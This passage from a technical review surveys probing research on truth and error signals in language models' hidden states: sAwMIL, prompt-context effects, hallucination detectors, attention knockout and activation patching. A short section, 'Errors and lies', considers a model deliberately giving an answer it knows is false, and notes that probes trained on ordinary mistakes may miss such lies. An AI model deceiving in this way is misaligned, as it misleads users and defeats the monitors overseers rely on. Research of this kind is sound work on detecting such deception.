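1. Train a linear classifier on the bags. At least one token in each true statement should land on the positive side, and every token in the other statements on the negative side.
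2. Score all the tokens in the true statements and keep a chosen top share. Label a token positive only if it is in that share and also belongs to the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia." in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." Label all other tokens negative.
3. Forget the bags and train an ordinary linear classifier on the individual tokens with their new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train two more probes in the same way, for "false" and "neither", and combine the three sets of scores into probabilities. They then apply conformal prediction, using separate labelled statements to determine when the evidence is too weak or ambiguous for a verdict. Unlike in lie detectors that average over tokens, a few strong tokens can determine the result.

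Tests of sAwMIL covered sixteen models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. sAwMIL outperformed a three-way linear classifier trained only on last tokens in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and topic. The two exceptions were chat models on word meanings, where the methods performed about equally well.

This count is weaker evidence about the last token than it seems. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained the rival classifier on last tokens, but in this comparison they applied it to every token of the test statement and used the highest score. A stray high score at "city" or "of" could therefore make it misclassify the statement. When the same classifier was applied only to the last token, it performed about as well as sAwMIL on topics in the training data. So the last token of a short statement seems to contain most of what a linear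 probe needs, at least when the researcher knows where the statement ends. sAwMIL did transfer better to topics absent from its training data, which is a more direct argument for training on all the tokens.

In real text, it is often unclear where a claim ends. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show how this can cause errors in a difference-in-means probe at layer 13 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For one false statement followed by a question, the probe correctly classified the statement as false at its full stop, with a score of 0.39, but classified it as true at the final question mark, with a score of 0.95. The probe also gave confident scores to words such as "the" and "of" before the text contained any claim.

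Those early scores are a good reason not to run a last-token probe over a whole text, but they aren't evidence against probing at the full stop. The probe's training included no hidden states from the middle of a sentence, so its output there is arbitrary. By contrast, sAwMIL classified nothing as true or false until the claim was complete. But its training had labelled every earlier token negative, so the lack of a classification there can't be independent evidence about where the model represents truth.

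Word identity is also a problem again with the invented statements. A probe on the last word might detect that "Marbate" is an unusual string of letters instead of detecting the model's lack of knowledge. A probe on the full stop is less exposed to this problem, though attention could carry the same information there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are a stand-in for missing knowledge and need further validation.

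### The same statement with a question before it

Attention lets anything earlier in the prompt influence the token a probe reads. Poulis and colleagues compared the bare statement "The city of Paris is in France." with the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained probes on the final token of each version, which was a full stop in the first and a colon in the second.

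For recalled facts, including negated statements and conjunctions, the two truth directions were almost at right angles. The directions for counting and arithmetic were also far apart in the early and middle layers but became more similar in the last layers. Poulis and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt to find out what caused the change.

| Text before the statement | Token the probe reads | Truth direction compared with the bare statement |
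|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | Colon after "Answer" | Almost at right angles for recalled facts |
| "Is the following correct?" | Full stop after "Answer" | Almost the same result as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | Full stop of the statement | Closely aligned |
| "Read the following sentence." | Colon after "Answer" | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with a question about truth |
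| "Green table running bright." | Colon after "Answer" | Low similarity in most layers, but higher than with a question about truth |

The probe's direction changes greatly only when the probe moves past the statement to the cue for an answer. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop gives nearly the same directions, so the colon does not cause the change. The question alone is not enough either, because the direction at the statement's full stop stays close to the original when the prompt contains the question but ends with the statement. At the cue, even a meaningless opening sentence produces part of the change, and a question about truth increases it.

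Poulis and colleagues present this mainly as an effect of instructing the model, but their controls suggest that the position of the probe matters at least as much. A probe placed after "Answer:" may detect the reply the model is about to give, as with the question prompts that Hong and colleagues used. The signal isn't tied to one reply word, though, since "TRUE or FALSE" prompts gave directions very similar to those from yes-or-no prompts.

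A probe trained on bare statements often did worse on prompts that included a question. For simple and negated city statements, its AUROC dropped sharply in certain layers. The drop was large and consistent for the counting tasks and smaller for arithmetic.

Training and testing with the question improved some results, but the gains were not general. At layer 25, the probe trained on single-operation sums already transferred well to recalled facts without the question, and it reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on them with it. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred poorly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the question helped mainly when a probe trained on counting was tested on recalled facts. The question also delayed the truth signal for counting over two cities, and a probe for three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on its own task with this prompt.

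### Sentences that come before

Other statements in the prompt can also change the score, and sometimes should. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models science questions with supporting facts. One question asks whether New York has its shortest daylight in December or June. Two premises state that New York lies in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. A final sentence calls one of the answers "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads that word.

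Here the probe reads a word that carries a meaning of its own, but the design prevents it from passing for truth. Schouten and colleagues ran every final sentence with both endings and combined the two results:

score = ½ (1 − p(ending "incorrect") + p(ending "correct"))

True and false answers therefore appear equally often with each word.

Some probes were trained without premises and then tested with them. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a logistic regression probe at layer 16 gave answers an average score of 0.50 without premises. With premises, answers that followed from them averaged 0.78, and answers that contradicted them averaged 0.24. The direction learned from isolated sentences thus responds to evidence in the text.

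The probe also responds to irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated ones or with random characters. On average, the unrelated premises moved the probe's score 0.90 times as far as the relevant ones did, and the random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. These figures measure only the size of the movement, so irrelevant text may raise some scores and lower others. Either way, a single verdict from the probe is unreliable when the statement appears in the middle of a longer text.

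Training with premises helped a logistic regression probe at layer 18 separate the two groups of answers more widely, with averages of 0.92 and 0.10. Unrelated premises now had 0.58 times the effect of relevant ones, and random characters had 0.52 times. Errors were not consistently smaller in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model.

Schouten and colleagues found no layer in the smaller Llama 2 model where probes both beat chance and were unaffected by the premises. If the model first assesses the last sentence without the premises, these probes did not detect that assessment at the word where they were applied.

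In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions for statements with and without context, using four models and four datasets. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers but closer together in the middle layers, so a probe trained on isolated statements may transfer better to statements with context in those middle layers.

Context can also contradict what a model has learned. Schouten and colleagues included prompts that declared true premises "incorrect". In its later layers, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was much more sensitive to this declaration after training to follow instructions than before. This suggests that such training makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. A probe on a chat model may then measure whether a sentence fits what the prompt has already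 said, which can differ from whether it is true.

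## Probes on the model's own answers: which tokens reveal an error

In the experiments so far, the model read statements that someone else had written. Researchers also train probes to predict whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. The labels then depend on the model, because different models get different questions wrong. Wrong answers are often called hallucinations, and *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for every kind of error, from false facts to arithmetic mistakes.

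A short statement ends soon after its last informative word, which makes the full stop a natural place to probe. A reply can continue long after it has given the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, use the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?" as an example. The reply begins "It is Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education" and ends with the name of the University of South Carolina. A probe could read any of these tokens:

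| Probe site | Token | What the model has processed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Last question token | The question mark | The question |
| Token before the answer | "is" | The question and "It is" |
| Exact answer token | "Columbia" | The question and the answer |
| Token after the answer | The first comma | The same, and a sign that the name is complete |
| Second-last token | "Carolina" | Nearly the whole reply |
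| Last token | The final full stop | The whole reply |

If the reply had named Charleston instead, the hidden states up to "is" would have been identical, so a probe at those tokens can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. The last token comes after the answer, but about twenty words on other things come between them.

### Finding the answer inside the reply

Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those whose change would alter whether the answer is correct, whatever comes afterwards. Changing "Columbia" would make the reply wrong, but changing "hub" to "centre" would not. To find these tokens automatically, they used a simpler procedure:

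1. If a task allows only a few answers, simple rules locate the one in the reply.
2. For open questions, the program searches the reply for the known correct answer.
3. If the correct answer isn't there, an instruction-tuned Mistral model copies the short answer out of the reply. It gets up to five attempts, and the copied text must appear word for word in the reply.

They discarded replies in which this procedure found no valid answer. In a separate test on 1,000 trivia questions, four models successfully extracted the answers from their own replies 95 to 99 per cent of the time.

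For open questions, Orgad and colleagues used a text search to find correct answers and, for efficiency, a language model to find only the wrong ones. If one method tends to select "Columbia" where the other would select "Columbia, South Carolina", a probe could learn the difference between the methods. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole signal, because Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract both correct and incorrect answers, and their probes at the exact answer still detected errors well.

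### The signal from the question to the end of the reply

Orgad and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with and without instruction training. The ten datasets covered trivia, films, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and other tasks. The models wrote free-form replies, always choosing the most probable next token. Orgad and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the output of the feed-forward block, which worked about as well as the residual stream in preliminary tests.

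A sweep of probes on the instruction-tuned Mistral model covered every layer and every token from the end of the question to the end of the reply. Probes generally worked best in the middle to later layers. The error signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the reply went on, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again towards the end, though not as high. Nearly all the datasets and models showed this pattern.

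The next table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on three datasets. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, Winobias contains questions about which of two people a pronoun refers to, and Math contains math problems. Orgad and colleagues chose the best layer for each token on validation data.

| Probe site | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
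|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last question token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Probes on the exact answer token score highest in every column, but their lead over probes on the last token is 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics and only 0.02 for Llama 3 on trivia. For the Mistral model without instruction training, the two scored almost the same on trivia, at 0.84 and 0.83. The lowest probability that this model gave to any exact answer token, a measure that needs no probe, did slightly better on the same task, at 0.85.

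A probe at the exact answer probably does more than recognise hard questions, because it can also help pick out correct answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. All 30 answers share the same hidden state at the last question token, so only a probe applied to the answer's own tokens can distinguish them. Selecting answers this way improved accuracy on all three tasks they tested, and by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions where the model itself showed no preference for the correct answer.

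However, the probes transferred poorly between tasks. Where they seemed to transfer, they usually predicted correctness no better than the model's output scores for the answer tokens. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness for different skills. This fits the layer sweeps, where results differed between recalled facts and counting.

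### What the question alone reveals

The strong signal right after the prompt suggests that a probe could predict an error before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained difference-in-means probes at the last question token of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On new TriviaQA questions, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. AUROC was low in the early layers, levelled off around the middle, and usually peaked in the second half.

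Some of this success could come from the wording of the question, since certain topics are harder for every model. To check this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on a numerical representation of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. This classifier beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. They then tested the probe and the classifier, without retraining, on questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums. The probe beat both the classifier and the model's stated confidence in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the hidden states contain information about the model's abilities that isn't in the wording. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60.

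The probe may be measuring confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and these replies counted as errors. Those questions had lower scores than the ones the models answered wrongly. The wrong answers with high scores included near misses about famous people. One Mistral model gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

When a model samples its answers, it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A probe that reads only the question gives both answers the same score, which limits how well it can do. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent risk of error on half the questions and an 80 per cent risk on the other half. Then 80 per cent of the wrong answers come from the risky half and 80 per cent of the correct ones from the safe half. Even a probe that recovered both risks exactly would have an AUROC of

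0.8 × 0.8 + ½ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8

The first term covers pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher risk score, and the second gives half credit for ties. This upper limit does not apply to a probe at the answer.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, train their probe to predict this risk directly. For each question, they sample ten answers and use the share of wrong ones as the label. The probe also learns which tokens of the prompt to read. It gives token j, with hidden state h_j, the weight

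α_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

where q is a learned list of numbers. A logistic regression then reads the weighted average of the hidden states. Learned weights improved the AUROC by up to 0.231 over a linear probe on the plain average. That linear probe read the last layer, though, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev found intermediate layers more informative, so the choice of layer may account for some of the gap. Detectors that also saw the answer did better still. The relative difference in AUROC averaged about 4 per cent on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and about 7 per cent on HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts.

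*ReLope* (2026) applies the same kind of learned weighting to models that process images as well as text. The last token had been the best fixed position in these models, but the weighted version can use every text and image token.

### Learning which tokens of the reply to read

Probing the exact answer requires a separate step to locate it in the text. In *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) object that this makes the detector depend on the language model that extracts the answer. Their method, HaMI, learns to select the tokens itself. Like the sAwMIL method for statements, it treats a text as a bag of tokens with a single label.

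HaMI gives every token in the reply an error score and averages the highest ⌊0.1 l⌋ + 1 scores, where l is the number of tokens in the reply. For a ten-token reply, it averages the top two. Training pushes this average up for wrong replies and down for correct ones, and an extra loss term keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens similar. The full version also multiplies the hidden states by a factor that depends on how consistent the model's answers are across several sampled replies.

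| Tokens read | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | Mistral 12B, TriviaQA | Mistral 12B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the reply | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| Second-last token | 0.878 | 0.778 | 0.849 | 0.807 |
| Last token | 0.890 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.825 |
| Tokens selected by HaMI | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

Selecting tokens raised AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.030 over using the last token. The replies averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the last token was never far from the answer. The consistency factor helped more. Without it, HaMI's AUROC for Llama on TriviaQA fell from 0.897 to 0.854. This is below the table's value for the last token, so that value must include the factor too.

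Token selection should matter more in longer replies, where a single wrong name may be surrounded by hundreds of unrelated tokens. The detector in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) computes a set of learned features for each token and keeps each feature's highest value across the reply, so different features can draw on different tokens. It performed about as well as HaMI on short answers, without needing repeated samples. Its advantage over probes at fixed positions was larger on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual replies. LongFact has no reference answers, so the labels came from GPT-5 mini's own knowledge and may contain more mistakes.

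Plain averaging sometimes works well, though it can dilute such a local signal. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes on "observer" models, which read answers that another model wrote. Averaging over the whole reply beat reading a single position in all 28 combinations of layer and observer model. The second-last token reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70, and averaging added at least another 0.1. At the end of the prompt, the AUROC was only about 0.52, compared with 0.72 to 0.82 in the table from Orgad and colleagues. This difference may arise because the observer will not write the answer itself. The single positions tested don't include the exact answer token, so the result doesn't contradict the peak that Orgad and colleagues found there.

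### Signals from the question and signals from the answer

When a probe at "Columbia" correctly predicts that the answer is right, it may depend on information that attention heads brought from "South Carolina" and "capital", which Luo and colleagues call a question-anchored signal. It could also rely on something in the reply itself, which they call an answer-anchored signal.

The experiments covered twelve Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models and two built for reasoning. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. GPT-4o marked the exact question tokens, meaning the subject ("South Carolina") and the property the question asks about ("capital").

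The main experiment used attention knockout, which blocks chosen links between tokens:

1. Train a probe at layer k and record its verdict on each answer.
2. Process the same question and answer again, but set the attention that later tokens pay to the exact question tokens to zero in layers 1 to k.
3. Apply the probe again. If its verdict changes, classify the answer as question-anchored. If not, classify it as answer-anchored.

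The probe's probabilities shifted a lot in the question-anchored group but barely moved at any layer in the answer-anchored group. Blocking random question tokens had a much smaller effect, so the shifts weren't just a result of disrupting attention. The pattern also held when the probe read the last token or the token before the answer.

Luo and colleagues then used token patching on questions the model had answered correctly, replacing the subject of each question with one from another question. For example, changing "South Carolina" to "Ohio" makes the answer "Columbia" incorrect. The probe's prediction changed far more often in the question-anchored group than in the other group. Patching random tokens had less effect in both groups.

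A third test removed the question and gave the model only its own reply. The probabilities again changed substantially in the question-anchored group and stayed nearly constant in the other. How much of the missing question the model can recover depends on the probe site. At "Columbia", it has processed only "It is Columbia". By the final full stop, it has also processed the later mentions of South Carolina, which partly replace the question.

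Question-anchored answers were more often correct than answer-anchored ones, and in PopQA they tended to concern better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal comes from combining the question and answer when the model has stored the relevant fact, and from patterns in the answer when it hasn't. They don't identify those patterns, but one candidate is phrasing that often accompanies a guess.

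They also used the distinction to improve error detection. One method trains a separate probe for each group and combines them using a third probe, which estimates the group an answer belongs to. The other strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question, depending on the estimated group. The second method worked better. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.791 on Natural Questions and from 0.776 to 0.831 on TriviaQA.

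Luo and colleagues describe the gain as up to 10 per cent. Across the six base models, it ranged from about 0.02 to 0.12. The largest increase, from 0.748 to 0.865, was in the smallest model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, no gain exceeded 0.04. The method trains extra parameters for every attention head, so some of the improvement may come from a more flexible detector.

### What a changed verdict measures

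An answer's group depends on whether one particular probe's classification changes, so the grouping reflects the probe as well as the model. A probe trained at another layer could group the same answers differently. The grouping also doesn't account for how far the probability moves, as two hypothetical answers show.

| Invented answer | Probability of being correct before knockout | After knockout | Change | Group |
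|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Answer-anchored |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Question-anchored |

Answer A depends much more on the question, but only answer B crosses the threshold of 0.5. Some difference between the groups therefore follows from the definition, because a verdict can change only if the probability shifts, and many small shifts leave the verdict unchanged. Still, the probabilities in the answer-anchored group barely moved, so cases like answer A must be uncommon. This lack of movement is better evidence for two distinct signals than the existence of two groups, because the rule could divide any continuous range of dependence into two groups.

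Luo and colleagues had also found two clusters before they defined the groups. They measured how strongly attention to the question tokens affected the probe's loss (its training error), and one cluster had values near zero. But the gradient of this loss is proportional to p − z, where p is the predicted probability of an error and z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. When the probe's prediction is confident and correct, p − z is close to zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on the question. The cluster near zero may therefore include many confident, correct verdicts that depend on the question, as well as answer-anchored ones.

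The link with well-known facts could also arise if blocking the question shifts the probe toward classifying every answer as an error. Only answers it first classified as correct could then change classification. Because the probe is usually right, the group that changed would contain more correct answers and more familiar subjects, even if the model used a single mechanism throughout. Comparing answers that started with the same classification and similar probabilities would test this. The patching experiment is a partial test because it uses only correct answers, but the probe may still have classified some of them as errors at first.

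Luo and colleagues could also predict an answer's group from the unaltered hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models they list. They call this self-awareness. A simpler reading is that the hidden states help predict whether another probe's verdict is stable, and that probe's initial confidence might also predict much of that stability.

### Errors and lies

A model can answer wrongly without lying, even if a probe can read the correct answer from its hidden states. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The probe for the model's choice often exceeds 90 per cent accuracy. The probe for the correct option is less accurate, but still more accurate than the model's own answers.

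This gap could mean that the model has information it fails to use. But the probe also learned from correct answers to similar questions, which may explain part of its advantage. Orgad and colleagues suggest that when a model encodes the right answer but gives a wrong one, its training to produce likely text may have outweighed factual accuracy. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive.

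An error detector can also miss a lie, because much of what it learns may be signs of uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues trained separate probes to recognise different patterns in a model's sampled answers. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 in identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Consistent mistakes thus seem harder to detect from the model's internal states than uncertain guesses.

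A deliberate falsehood may leave few signs of uncertainty, since the model has the correct fact available. If a model can name South Carolina's capital correctly but is about to answer "Charleston" deliberately, a probe at the last question token may well predict a correct answer. A probe at "Charleston" has a better chance of detecting the error if it responds to the mismatch between the city and the question. A probe trained on ordinary mistakes may not respond to that mismatch, because it can predict many of those mistakes from the model's uncertainty.

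## Interventions: which hidden states and components carry the verdict

A probe may respond to information that the model never uses. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and short question answering, but left open whether models use what these probes detect. To find out, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running and measure the effect on the answer.

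### Swapping Chicago for Toronto

Marks and Tegmark began with a prompt that shows the task through two examples. It labels "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." with "This statement is: TRUE" and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland." with "This statement is: FALSE". The prompt ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the model has to supply the label. A second prompt changes only "Chicago" to "Toronto", which makes the last statement true.

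The experiment, called activation patching, has four steps:

1. Run the Toronto prompt and save the hidden state at every token and layer.
2. Run the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer, replace the hidden state with the saved one from the same place. The rest of the computation continues from the altered state.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next word.
4. Repeat for every other combination of token and layer.

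Suppose the unaltered Chicago prompt gives "TRUE" a probability of 0.1 and "FALSE" a probability of 0.8, so the recorded difference in log probability is about −2.1. If swapping one hidden state changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the difference rises to about 0.7 and the answer changes from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

Some results follow from the set-up alone. The text before the city name is the same in both prompts, so swapping hidden states there changes nothing. Swapping the starting vector of the city name turns one prompt into the other, and swapping the last layer's state at the final token produces the other prompt's answer. The informative swaps are between these two points. A swap there has an effect only if the two prompts produce different hidden states at that place and a later part of the model uses the difference.

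### Three groups of hidden states

In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of hidden states that changed the answer.

| Group | Tokens | Probable content |
|---|---|---|
| City-name states | "Chicago" or "Toronto" | Which city the statement is about |
| End-of-statement states | "Canada" and the full stop | Whether the statement is true |
| Answer states | The last token of the prompt | The label the model is about to give |

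The content of the answer states is the easiest to confirm. Marks and Tegmark applied the model's final step, which converts a vector into next-word probabilities, directly to these states. The most probable words were ones such as "true", "True" and "TRUE".

The deepest hidden state in the end-of-statement group is at the full stop in layer 15 of 40. Marks and Tegmark's plots of true and false statements look much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers, so truth can still be read at the full stop in layers where swapping the hidden state no longer affects the label. Presumably, attention heads have by then copied the information used for the answer to the final token. A probe at a later layer may therefore score just as well while reading information that no longer influences the label.

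Marks and Tegmark only hypothesise that the end-of-statement states hold the statement's truth. The Toronto run differs from the Chicago run in other ways that could reverse the answer. The full stop might encode only that the city is Toronto, and the model could then combine this with "Canada" at the final token. Or the full stop might encode whether the city and country match, which coincides with truth as long as the statement contains no "not".

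A different swap would help rule out the first possibility. Researchers could put the full stop's hidden state from "The city of Lima is in Peru." into the Chicago prompt. The answer should change to "TRUE" if that hidden state holds a verdict, but stay "FALSE" if it holds only the name of the city, because Lima isn't in Canada either.

A swap with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places. If both "Canada" and the full stop carry the verdict, replacing the hidden state at one leaves the other intact, and the answer may barely change even though the model uses both. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patched run so that it can replace any set of hidden states, which allows both to be replaced at once.

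The pattern also depends on the model and the statement. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 both carried information about the whole statement at the full stop. The 70-billion-parameter version did so for city statements but not for statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." A successful patch at the full stop thus shows that changing the hidden state there can change the answer to that prompt, but not that the model generally represents truth there.

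### Adding a truth direction

In their second test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one kind of statement and added the resulting truth direction to the hidden states at the end of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. As in the city prompt, two labelled examples came before each statement. Because the direction isn't a hidden state copied from a particular run, adding it doesn't bring in a particular city. If the direction carried only facts about cities, it should not help the model label a translation.

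They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false training statement to the score of the average true one. Call this shift θ. They then compared the model's answers with and without it, using the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), written PD:

normalised indirect effect = (PD_false+θ − PD_false) / (PD_true − PD_false)

The denominator is the distance between the model's ordinary answers to false and true statements. The numerator is the part of this distance that the shift covers. With invented numbers, suppose the average is −0.6 for false statements, 0.7 for true ones, and 0.5 for false statements after the shift:

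(0.5 − (−0.6)) / (0.7 − (−0.6)) = 1.1 / 1.3 = 0.85

For the reverse test, they subtracted θ from true statements and measured how far the model's answers moved towards its answers for false statements. The value can exceed 1 if the model labels the altered statements more confidently than the real ones.

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
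|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "x is larger than y" | Difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "x is larger than y" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
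| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The first row has the strongest results for the 13-billion-parameter model. A direction learned from statements about cities covered 85 per cent of the distance from false to true and 97 per cent of the way back. The training set contained as many negated statements as affirmative ones, so the polarity-dependent part of the direction cancels in the averages, leaving only the general truth direction. However, all the Spanish test statements were affirmative, so a direction that represented whether a word matched its translation would have worked too.

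Logistic regression again did much worse in the smaller model, with 0.33 and 0.52. The scaling may explain part of this gap. Under Marks and Tegmark's rule, the logistic shift is the projection of the difference between the two averages onto the logistic direction, so it can never be longer than the difference-in-means shift and is usually shorter. In the earlier invented example with famous cities, the difference-in-means shift is (4, 0), which has length 4, and the logistic shift is (2, −2), which has length about 2.8.

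Length may also explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. The truth directions for the two kinds of comparison are opposite in that model, so they largely cancel when averaged and leave a short shift. In the 70-billion-parameter model, where the directions agree, the effect hardly changed.

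The last two rows raise doubts about the claim that these directions represent truth. Their training data consisted of passages of text ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one, with no factual statements. The difference-in-means direction from this data still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to some of the truth directions. One reason may be that truth and likelihood nearly coincide for the Spanish statements, with a correlation of 0.95. For negated Spanish statements the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the test on them would show whether the direction represents truth or likelihood. If it represents likelihood, adding it should push the answers the wrong way. Marks and Tegmark list the strength of the measured effects among the questions they could not answer.

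In the 70-billion-parameter model, patching had not shown the full-stop pattern for Spanish statements, yet shifting the end-of-statement states on the same statements had effects of 0.81 and 0.95. This may be because patching replaces one state, while the shift changes the whole group at once. But later layers may also respond to a truth signal at the full stop even when the model doesn't normally put one there. A large indirect effect is therefore stronger evidence about how later layers react to a direction than about what the model does without intervention.

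### Shifting selected attention heads

Patching or shifting a hidden state changes the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. To find which parts of the model supply the truth signal, researchers examine the output of each attention head before it is added to that sum. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one probe for each head of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

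Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. They recorded the output of every head at the last token of each pair and trained the probes to tell true answers from false ones.

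Probes on many heads did no better than chance. The best, on a head in layer 14, classified 83.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly. Always answering "false" would have scored about 56 per cent, because the dataset contains more false answers than true ones. A probe that read all 1,024 heads together reached only 84.4 per cent, so one head held nearly all the information a linear probe could find in the full set. The information was concentrated in the early to middle layers, and a few heads stood out in each. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) probed whole layers instead of single heads and also found that probes on this model and dataset worked best at layers 11 to 14.

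Li and colleagues then changed the outputs of the 48 heads with the best probes while the model wrote its answers. They added this vector to the output of each chosen head at every new token:

shift = α · σ · θ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the intervention. They used the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers as the direction, and chose α = 15 after trying a range of values.

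| Model | True answers, before and after | True and informative score | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6%, 49.1% | 30.5%, 43.5% | 25.7%, 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7%, 66.6% | 32.5%, 65.1% | 27.8%, 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6%, 88.6% | 51.5%, 74.0% | 33.3%, 38.9% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For these two, Li and colleagues found the heads and directions using half of the questions, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. For LLaMA, they found the heads and directions using only 5 per cent of the questions. The middle score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always answers "I have no comment" would score perfectly on truth alone. Dividing that score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative ones, which fell from about 93 to 84 per cent for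 Vicuna.

The shift is the same for every question, so it carries no information about which answer is right. It can only make the model more inclined to use information it already has, or more cautious. LLaMA wrote many more true answers with the shift, but its multiple-choice score barely changed, which suggests that the gain came partly from caution. In the multiple-choice test, the model writes nothing, and an answer counts as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the alternatives.

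Individual answers show the same limits. The intervention changed LLaMA's answer about which city has the most miserable weather all the time from Seattle to a statement that there is no such city. But its answer about opening an umbrella indoors changed from one false statement, "It will fall apart", to another, that the umbrella will not work. Of the 17 answers about weather, the intervention corrected five, turned one from true to false and left ten false.

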